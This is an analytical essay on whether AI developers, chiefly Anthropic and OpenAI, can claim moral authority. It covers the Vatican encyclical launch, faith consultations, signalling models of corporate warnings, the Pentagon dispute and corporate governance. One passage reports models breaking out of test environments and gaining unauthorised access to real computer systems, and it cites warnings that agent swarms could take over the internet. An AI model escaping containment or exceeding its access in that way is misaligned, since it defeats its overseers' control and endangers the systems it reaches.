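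In a speech that Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, faces commercial and political pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing, however sincere its staff are. He said the world therefore needed "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", and concluded that the Church should judge the companies. His reasoning is close to the sceptics' argument about profit.

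He asked for the Church's help with questions including how poor countries could share in the gains from AI when a few rich ones build it, and how families could flourish alongside it. He also asked the Church to consider what AI models are, and said his team had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", though he didn't know what this meant.

Leo had already answered that last question in paragraph 99 of the encyclical, where he wrote that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and have no moral conscience. Both men could still be right, because a model might contain something that works like fear without feeling any. But Olah was asking the Church to keep the question open just after the pope had taken a position on it.

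### What happened before the launch

On 29 September *The New York Times* published an investigation by its religion correspondent, Elizabeth Dias, into Anthropic's dealings with religious thinkers. According to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), Dias reported that Olah was alarmed by an advance copy of the document, particularly its position on AI consciousness, and proposed that Anthropic withdraw from the launch. But he decided to take part because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns.

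The fullest summary is Hale (2026), *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical*, a newsletter article by a Catholic writer who strongly supports the pope. According to Hale, Vatican officials had approached Anthropic because it seemed to put ethics first. Cardinal Michael Czerny invited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined, and Olah went instead. Two participants told the *Times* that Olah and his team had privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take the possibility of machine consciousness seriously.

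Hale treats this as a company's attempt to edit Church doctrine. The reported request was milder, and someone who sincerely believes that a machine might suffer has a moral reason to make it. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, although it's unclear which answer would suit it better, because a product that seems almost alive attracts attention but one with moral rights would be awkward to sell. Whatever the motive, paragraph 99 denied that AI has experiences, and Leo presented the document with Olah beside him.

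The episode is good evidence that the Vatican controlled its own teaching, but the Vatican had less control over how the launch looked. Fr Ricky Manalo, a priest who has taken part in Vatican meetings with AI developers, warned Roewe beforehand that Olah's presence wasn't a blessing on the company. Yet Leo publicly thanked Olah, and TechRound reported that people spent the next day joking online that the pope had joined Anthropic. The jokes depended on everyone knowing that he hadn't, but they also show that many people noticed the association, and few of them are likely to have read paragraph 99.

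### Consultations with faith leaders

Whereas the Church had set the terms in Rome, Anthropic set them at the meetings it had been holding with religious thinkers since the autumn of 2025. About 15 Christian thinkers visited its San Francisco offices in late March 2026, and a meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants. The March group discussed Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have. Several Catholics had already contributed to it, including Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior Vatican official, and Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University.

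This is influence over a product, which the UN never had over members of the Global Compact, though it's hard to say how much influence. Green told Scientific American that everyone at his meeting wanted to listen, but that there was also "a question of what do we do with this information". He rejected the charge that Anthropic was using religion to polish its image, arguing that religious thinkers would quickly spot insincerity. His first-hand testimony has some value, but he isn't the most independent judge, because he helped to write the company's document. In the same article, Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubted that outsiders could usefully guess at executives' sincerity and preferred to judge what companies do and what their business rewards.

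Secrecy makes the consultations even harder to assess. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), The Salt Lake Tribune's version of Dias's report, describes nondisclosure agreements and demands that key parts of many conversations stay confidential. Technology companies often ask visitors to sign such agreements, and some participants have spoken publicly anyway. But an adviser who can't reveal the advice can't say whether the company followed it, and so loses the main threat available to someone who lends a company moral authority. The agreements also fit badly with Olah's request for outside critics who would tell AI companies when they were failing.

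Other companies have also approached religious institutions. In *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, Fauria (2026) reports for the Associated Press that representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican and that Microsoft has been especially active in religious outreach. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views.

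Scholars of religion told Fauria that this misunderstands what religions are. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objected to treating a religion as a rule book from which outsiders can extract principles. That picture suits Judaism, Christianity and Islam, which centre on scripture, better than faiths whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the idea of world religions, added that people we now call Buddhists and Hindus didn't think of themselves as belonging to clearly bounded religions before European scholars arrived. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's independent Oversight Board, feared that AI would mix the traditions and fail to make sense of any of them.

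Their criticism concerns how models learn values, but it also raises a problem for borrowing moral authority. A bishop has moral authority with Catholics because he speaks for a particular tradition that they hold sacred. No group of believers holds a blend of 15 traditions sacred or defers to it. Anthropic, which says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition, can reply that it is looking for accumulated knowledge about how good character forms. That is a sensible aim, but a company that takes ideas from religious thinkers because they seem good is learning from those thinkers, which gives it no claim to the trust that believers place in them.

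### Endorsement, instruction and the effect on audiences

The Vatican mildly endorsed Anthropic by choosing it, and Leo's thanks strengthened the endorsement. The Vatican also tried to instruct the company and the rest of the industry through a text that rejected the idea that technical power brings a right to rule. The instruction visibly failed to persuade on AI consciousness, since Olah described his team's unsettling findings at the same event. The Global Compact and the Rome Call also combined a little endorsement with a little instruction, since companies got to use a respected name and accepted principles that nobody enforced.

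The clearest sign that any audience saw Anthropic as having moral standing came before the launch. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government cancelled a $200 million contract and declared the company a supply chain risk. Fourteen Catholic theologians and scholars, including Green, then told a court that Anthropic had acted as "a responsible and moral corporate citizen".

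This counts against the claim that companies can *only* borrow moral authority. The scholars praised Anthropic for doing something that hurt its own interests, and Vatican officials reportedly invited it because it already had a reputation for ethics. If so, the company needed some moral standing of its own before the Church would lend it more. The scholars' support still does not amount to deference, because they knew the facts of the dispute and judged for themselves.

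After Dias's report, Anthropic also began to lose some goodwill over the association. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained that the company had courted religious leaders with lavish hospitality while binding them to silence. Hale still credited Olah with good faith, but accused the industry of refusing to recognise any authority above itself. Religious thinkers had been the audience most likely to be impressed by the launch, and several now had reason to be more wary of it.

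We can't tell whether the wider public came to trust Anthropic more, because no survey seems to have measured its standing before and after the launch. But Pope Francis's climate encyclical apparently did little to change average opinion on climate change, so sharing a platform with a pope probably couldn't raise public trust in a company by much.

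## What sets AI developers apart, and whether their warnings prove sincerity

Vatican officials reportedly invited Anthropic to Rome because it already seemed to put ethics first. It earned that reputation partly by warning people about its own products, which mining companies and clothing brands rarely do. Its main rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have given similar warnings. A company that warns against its own product appears to speak against its own interest, which would answer the sceptics' main objection to corporate moral authority. But a warning is good evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be unlikely to give it.

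### Claims to serve all of humanity

Companies usually say they serve their customers. Even when Microsoft proposed a neutral "Digital Switzerland", it promised to protect customers. The leading AI developers claim to serve everyone, including people who will never use their products.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A trustee with a fiduciary duty must by law put someone else's interests first, but humanity has no obvious way to sue OpenAI. Google DeepMind says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Anthropic says it exists to ensure that "the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI".

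The companies have backed these claims to different degrees. OpenAI promised in its charter that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Keeping the promise would be very expensive, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition is met, and it has never acted on the promise. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so DeepMind's staff work for a listed company that earns most of its money from advertising. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it withdrew both promises in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual ownership arrangements that are supposed to protect their missions.

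A company can also present its own growth as a service to humanity, as OpenAI does in *The truth Elon left out*, its account of its dispute with co-founder Elon Musk. OpenAI recalls that Musk gave it no chance of success without billions of dollars, and it describes its current structure, which includes a for-profit company, as a way to advance its mission. That may be true, since the best models are very expensive to train. But if so, outsiders can't test the claim by checking whether OpenAI pursues money, because a company devoted to humanity would raise as much as it could, just as one devoted to its investors would.

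### Control over the expertise needed to check them

A government that wants to know how dangerous a new AI model is has to rely heavily on the company that built it. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that frontier AI developers increasingly control the "technical decisions, infrastructure, and expertise" that effective governance requires. He adds that technology companies have come to accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

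Climate science is easier to check than an AI developer's claims, because scientists elsewhere can repeat the work. Much of what matters about an unreleased AI model, such as how it behaved during training, is known only inside the company. When few outsiders can judge a developer's results, people have to pay more attention to its motives, even if the claim is purely technical.

As a remedy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety promises. He named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Two months later, he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work.

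Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that this will work. The law requires banks to accept supervisors, and a bank that defies them faces heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the AI evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the industry's own funders matched the engineers' pay, the evaluators would hardly be independent. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Karpf is predicting how evaluators will behave, and has no evidence yet that these evaluators have become lenient. Still, while the arrangement is voluntary, Anthropic can end it, much as a company can leave the Global Compact.

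### Writing the values of AI models

More than a billion people now use AI models, and the developers decide how those models respond to moral questions. Anthropic does this through Claude's constitution, and OpenAI through a similar document called the Model Spec. The Model Spec also includes a ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. Google has published shorter guidelines for its Gemini app, mostly a list of outputs to avoid.

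A few employees do much of this writing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design Claude's "character/constitution/spec", as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Companies have also consulted outsiders, including religious thinkers whom Anthropic invited to its offices, but no electorate or treaty authorised them to do this work.

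AI developers have a great deal of influence through their chatbots, but it isn't necessarily moral authority. A Catholic who follows a bishop's teaching knows whose teaching it is, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how to settle a quarrel with a sister may take its advice without thinking about the company at all, or may trust it because it has been right about other things. That user defers to the model, and perhaps to its apparent knowledge, but has formed no opinion about whether the company is selfless.

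In its documents, Anthropic instructs Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when it advises people. This is a claim to be disinterested, and outsiders can test it by asking Claude to help with one article that criticises Anthropic and another that criticises a competitor, then comparing the results.

### Building a danger because others would build it less safely

In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that if people were going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which has presented itself as the more careful company. Amodei now also argues that a decision not to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Google made a similar argument when it withdrew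 its promises on weapons and surveillance, saying that "democracies should lead in AI development".

The argument depends on three assumptions: that someone else would soon build the technology anyway, that the company is safer than its competitors, and that its caution does more good than its entry does harm by speeding up those competitors. The industry's history casts most doubt on the third, since OpenAI was founded out of distrust of Google and Anthropic out of distrust of OpenAI, and each added a competitor to the race.

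Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in 2024 and later led one of its research infrastructure teams, believes the company sped up the AI race by improving the best models, giving Chinese developers better models to copy, and pressuring OpenAI and Google (*A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, 2026). Amodei replies that a leading company can also pull its competitors towards safer behaviour, which he calls a race to the top. He asks people who take jobs at Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured which is larger.

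In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defends safety-minded companies that keep building powerful AI. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that these companies should stop whatever others do. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause. If governments can't agree on one, he wants careful companies to be as far ahead as possible and to use their lead to make their most advanced models safe. They would release those models only when a reckless competitor was about to catch up.

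Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalistic race. He is right about what outsiders can see, because a careful company and an ambitious one would both build as fast as they could for years and would behave differently only at the end, when the careful one held back. Outsiders would therefore get their best evidence of which kind of company they were dealing with very late.

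In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superhuman AI and writes as So8res (2026), says he isn't sure whether it is right to build something that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than others. But he thinks that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly make it necessary. On this view, a company can use this excuse only if it also campaigns hard for a general slowdown, so when it warns the public, it is only doing what it was already obliged to do.

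### When a warning is evidence

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that listeners can still learn something from cheap talk, but learn less as the speaker's interests diverge from theirs.

Suppose a company knows how dangerous its product is on a scale from 0 to 1. The government doesn't know, considers every value equally likely, and wants rules exactly as strict as the danger justifies. The company wants rules 0.1 laxer than the government does, so it can't be trusted to give an exact figure. If the danger were 0.8, the company would report 0.7. The government would learn to add 0.1 to the company's reports, and the company would then report an even lower figure.

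The government can believe vaguer messages. In the most informative stable outcome, the company says "high" when the danger is above 0.7 and "low" when it is below. The government can't tell where in each range the danger lies, so it sets the rules at the midpoint, which is 0.85 after "high" and 0.35 after "low". When the danger is exactly 0.7, the company wants rules of 0.6, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no preference between the messages. It does better by saying "high" when the danger is above 0.7 and "low" when it is below, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted rules at least 0.25 laxer than the government did, the government would learn nothing from its messages.

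In this example the government learns more from a warning, which puts the danger between 0.7 and 1, than from reassurance, which leaves anything from 0 to 0.7 possible. Randall Calvert made a related point about political advice in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985). An adviser who likes a project will recommend it unless the evidence against it is strong, so a recommendation reveals little, but opposition shows that the evidence is bad. For this reason, Calvert concluded that a decision-maker can sometimes learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one.

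Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in experiments published in 1966 that ordinary people reason in a similar way. Participants read a criminal's or a prosecutor's views on how much power courts and prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for less power, which would have suited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

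Readers of that interview knew what a criminal would want, but it is much less clear what an AI developer wants. Suppose the company in the example would benefit from rules 0.1 *stricter* than the government prefers, perhaps because smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. The dividing line then moves from 0.7 to 0.3, so the company would call the danger "high" anywhere between 0.3 and 1. The government would learn much less from hearing that word.

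### How much a warning should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a firm is sincere, meaning that it believes what it says about danger and cares about that danger, and that 90 per cent of sincere firms give warnings, compared with 20 per cent of self-interested ones.

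Out of 100 such firms, 30 would be sincere, and 27 of those would give a warning. The other 70 would be self-interested, and 14 of those would give one. Of the 41 firms that warn, 27 are sincere, so a warning raises the chance that a firm is sincere from 30 per cent to about 66 per cent. If warnings also attract customers or favourable laws, more self-interested firms will give them. If 70 per cent of self-interested firms do, 49 of them warn alongside the 27 sincere ones, and the chance that a firm that warns is sincere is 27 in 76, or about 36 per cent.

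The table adds two more cases, silence and a costly signal. A costly signal is an act that an insincere firm would lose too much by imitating. All the percentages are invented.

| What the observer sees | Sincere firms that do this | Self-interested firms that do this | Chance that the firm is sincere (0.3 beforehand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that doesn't pay | 90% | 20% | 0.66 |
| Silence, when warnings don't pay | 10% | 80% | 0.05 |
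| A warning that pays | 90% | 70% | 0.36 |
| A costly act | 40% | 4% | 0.81 |

The costly act is the best evidence of sincerity in the table, even though most sincere firms don't perform it, because very few self-interested firms do. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the percentages of sincere and self-interested firms that perform it. The dispute over AI companies' warnings is therefore largely about how often a self-interested company would give them.

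### The two readings of the autumn 2026 warnings

In 2023 Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the summer of 2026, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *'Gambling with our lives'*, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The warnings became more urgent that September, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman supported the proposal and later took part in a UN Security Council meeting on AI.

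The Associated Press, in a report ABC News published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), asked what the companies had to gain and pointed to the coming midterm elections and both companies' plans to sell shares on a nervous stock market. Experts and former government evaluators told the news agency that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for years. An OpenAI spokesperson said that company had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

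Others made harsher versions of this case. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing down. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, described a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic had used for marketing (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

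Three weeks after the Associated Press report, Alexander answered the cynics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He started with people who have no AI company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest award with Yann LeCun in 2018, both began warning the public in 2023. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

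Alexander also showed that Amodei had held these views for a long time. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a long debate about how to prevent superhuman AI from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they would cooperate. Similarly, in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

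This history is strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger to sell shares. Amodei had nothing to sell in 2013, so his warning belongs in the first row of the table. On those figures, it would raise the chance of sincerity to 0.66. Repeating it in 2026, when warnings might be profitable, would raise that only to about 0.71. The surveys show that many informed people without a financial stake hold the same belief, so it is less surprising that an executive would hold it too.

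However, people can change in 13 years, especially if they become very rich, and a chief executive's beliefs don't determine how a company behaves. Alexander's evidence concerns what the executives believe, while the Associated Press was mainly asking why they spoke so loudly in September and why they asked for these particular rules. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still choose the timing and the rules that best suit their company.

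The remedies developers propose are a better test of self-interest than their warnings. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make competitors adopt practices it already has. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant to reassure governments that feared losing to China. But if he is right, Anthropic would lose little commercially by supporting the slowdown, so his support is weak evidence of selflessness.

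Alexander also thinks a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and he has a point about the simplest version. A company that tells voters its product might kill them invites politicians to ban it. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to do roughly that the same week Amodei published his essay, after another warning from inside the industry. A more careful schemer might still have gambled that no ban would pass, since President Trump was dismissing the danger as a hoax. But the gamble would have meant annoying a president who had already shown he would punish Anthropic.

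### Sincere belief as a licence

The business analyst Ben Thompson had offered a third explanation in June. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) began by sympathising with the cynics. In April, Anthropic had said that its model Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly. Two months later it released a version with safeguards, called Fable. Anthropic objected when the US government then ordered it to cut off foreign users because of a reported way around the safeguards.

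Thompson thinks these actions made good business sense because AI companies lose huge sums on models that cheaper competitors soon copy, so they need direct relationships with users. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic is lying about safety, but he argues that its belief in its own commitment to safety gives it "license to aggressively favor its business". If the safest company ought to win, whatever helps Anthropic win also helps humanity. A sincere executive might therefore miss a conflict between profit and safety that a cynical one would notice.

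Zarkesh describes from the inside how Anthropic's position changed. At first the company wasn't sure whether to try to make models more capable at all. Then it decided to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable, as long as Anthropic was making that progress. Zarkesh still thinks that Amodei cares deeply about the world and that the company chooses altruistic staff. But it disturbed him that Anthropic needed such strong reasons before it would risk falling behind.

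Zarkesh also noticed that the company had a reason to think badly of its competitors. The more trustworthy OpenAI seemed, the harder it became for people who saw themselves as altruists to justify racing against it. He says he didn't realise how much this had affected his own reasoning until he had left.

Thompson's argument exposes a weakness in the Bayesian example, which has only two kinds of firm. Some sincere firms would give up their lead if safety required it, while others would treat their own success as the best safety measure. Both would warn the public, so the public couldn't tell them apart by their warnings. If half of the sincere firms were self-sacrificing, a firm that gave a profitable warning would have only about a 0.18 chance of being one of them. The distinction matters because moral authority depends on seeming disinterested, and a company that honestly believes its victory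 is good for the world still has an enormous stake in winning. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company by late November.

However, this argument can be made to fit any decision Anthropic makes. If every profitable decision shows that the company is using its licence, and every unprofitable one is good publicity, nothing it did could count in its favour. A fair test has to use decisions where the company's interests clearly conflicted with its stated principles.

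### What individuals gave up

Some of the clearest sacrifices came from people who left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani. In *Scoop*, an Axios interview by Mills (2026), Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

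He had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI and still owned shares in it. This does little to weaken his warning, because he accused both companies, and a general panic about AI would have lowered the value of his shares. He also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that competition would force it to do so later. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he believed in the danger, but not that Anthropic had done anything wrong.

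Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. An OpenAI exit agreement from that year let departing employees keep shares they had already earned if they signed it. Kokotajlo refused because signing meant promising not to criticise the company. He estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, and Alexander puts their value at $2 million. After the agreements became public, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would remove the clause, Business Insider reported. Kokotajlo may therefore have lost nothing, but he didn't know that when he refused, so his refusal is still evidence that he was willing to lose the shares.

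Both men help Alexander's case that fear of AI is genuine, because they stood to gain more by keeping quiet, but they add little support to the companies' claims to be selfless. If anything, a company loses moral standing when people give up a fortune to criticise it.

Current employees provide weaker evidence, but still some. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI models do what people intend (alignment science), publicly agreed with Coxon and said that the company had no plan yet. Few companies would welcome such a remark shortly before selling shares to the public. Hubinger kept his job, which suggests that he risked less than Coxon, but also that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of criticism from its staff.

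### What Anthropic risked against the Pentagon

The best example of a costly act by a company is Anthropic's refusal to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department had wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

The contract Anthropic lost was small for a company of its size, but the government's other penalties were much more serious. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with the company. According to DW, Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk also required other defence contractors to certify that they didn't use its models in their work for the military. Many large companies sell to the Pentagon, so this requirement threatened far more revenue than the original contract. Anthropic had received warnings before it finally refused, so it knew it was taking a risk.

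Federal judge Rita Lin ruled in August 2026 that the government had acted illegally. MeriTalk reports that she found for Anthropic on free speech, due process and administrative law. She wrote in her order that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026). That finding makes the refusal better evidence of sincerity, because it suggests that the punishment was real and severe. Anthropic still faced a probable appeal and was fighting another designation in a separate court, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

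Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Many people admired its stand, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Anthropic could hardly have counted on this, and giving up the US government's goodwill for consumer subscriptions would have been a risky trade. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately and said the contract contained similar limits. Anthropic's refusal looks more impressive if those limits are weaker than its own, but if they are as strong, OpenAI secured the same principle without the sacrifice.

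The dispute shows that Anthropic would accept serious losses to keep two specific limits. It isn't evidence of general neutrality, since the company was willing to serve the military in other ways. It also doesn't show that Anthropic would give up its lead over other developers, because the Pentagon asked it to loosen its rules, not to slow development.

### Costs to a developer's lead

Slowing down is the sacrifice that would best support the autumn warnings, and developers have done some of it. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from improving its models to safety. He also praises OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text during training, which developers normally guard because competitors can use them to judge a company's progress. OpenAI published them without any promise that others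 would follow. But he notes that OpenAI may expect a slowdown based on those figures to suit it better than the alternatives.

Google has less evidence of sincerity to offer. Its best-known sacrifice was in 2018, when it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested. It made its promise about weapons soon afterwards and kept it for less than seven years.

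In October Amodei argued publicly with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, about whether Anthropic's record showed real sacrifice. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides. Amodei listed decisions that he said had cost the company money, including its support for a California AI safety law, strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos, the Pentagon dispute and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Calvin pointed to, among other things, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft law that would have overridden much state regulation.

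Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive and doesn't regard any of them as a scheme. He thinks other considerations compelled the company to act in several cases, which would make them less useful as evidence. Amodei replied that some of Calvin's examples were ordinary business and that the company had handled others badly, but he maintained that the sacrifices far outweighed them. A list of sacrifices chosen by the company's own chief executive can't establish that, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how often it faced a similar choice and took the profitable option.

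Calvin's most damaging example was a promise that Anthropic had given up. Its safety policy once committed it to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough, even if its competitors carried on. A new version in 2026 removed that commitment. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and a company that thinks stopping alone would only help its rivals has an honest reason to want that flexibility. But the old commitment had been a credible signal because it gave that flexibility up, and audiences now have reason to expect that Anthropic will drop other voluntary promises when they become hard to keep.

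## Whether legal structure can make a company's selflessness believable

Anthropic could drop its promise to slow down because the promise was part of a company policy it was free to rewrite. A promise with legal force is harder to abandon. Hansmann argued that donors trust non-profits partly because the law stops the people in charge from pocketing the surplus. A company that bound itself as firmly might earn some of the same trust. It would have to limit what its owners can take, stop them from repealing the limit, and let somebody outside the company enforce it.

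### What Delaware law asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013. Directors of an ordinary company must look after its shareholders' financial interests, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against the interests of other people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter.

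The difference matters most when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty because it was so much more than the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the public and rejected the offer.

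Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that neither the statute nor the courts have specified how directors should balance conflicting interests. A board meets its duty if its decision is informed, free of personal interest, and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgement would approve it. One AI company could therefore delay a risky model while another released a similar one, without either board breaking the law.

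Only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so the people the company is supposed to benefit can't. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth, whichever is less. They often have little reason to sue for more public benefit, because winning would reduce the value of their own shares. Such cases are so rare that directors still have no ruling to guide them.

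The law doesn't limit a public benefit corporation's profits. Shareholders can receive dividends and sell their shares at any price. Since 2020, a simple majority of shareholders has been able to approve a board's proposal to turn the company back into a conventional one, unless its charter requires a larger vote. The legal form allows directors to put the public first, but anyone who wants proof of selflessness needs to look at what each company has added to that form.

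### OpenAI from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, so nobody could receive its profits. Fried and Reiter quote its founding aim of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors and could overrule or dismiss its managers. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, elected officials who supervise charities on the public's behalf, could intervene if the directors neglected the charity's purpose.

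By 2019 the directors had concluded that donations wouldn't pay for the research they planned. To raise $1 billion from Microsoft, they moved OpenAI's staff and operations into a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors and employees could earn. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, and anything above it would go to the charity. If a $10 million investment had produced $3 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the charity the other $2 billion. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought was possible.

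OpenAI bound itself more tightly than any ordinary public benefit corporation does. The charity's directors kept full control of the subsidiary and had no duty to its investors that could override the mission. OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to have a financial stake, and it told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The directors used their power on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Altman as chief executive. They seem to have acted partly because they feared he was putting products ahead of safety, although Fried and Reiter allow that they may have had other reasons. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. An executive told the board that it couldn't have a duty to let the company die, and one director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Five days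 after the dismissal, the board gave way and Altman returned. All but one of the remaining directors left the board.

No investor or court had overruled the directors, and they had acted within their legal powers. But a board can't make researchers stay, and an AI company without its researchers is worth very little. Many of the employees also owned a stake in the business. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls employees with shares "superstakeholders", because they can push a company towards profit more effectively than outside investors can. OpenAI's staff may simply have trusted Altman more than a board that had barely explained itself, but many of them also stood to gain from reversing its decision.

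### The conditions set by the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would remove the profit cap and leave the charity with a large stake in the business but no control over it. Fried and Reiter report that the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. OpenAI needed approval from the two attorneys general, and after talks with them it announced in May 2025 that the charity would stay in control. The attorneys general approved the revised plan that October.

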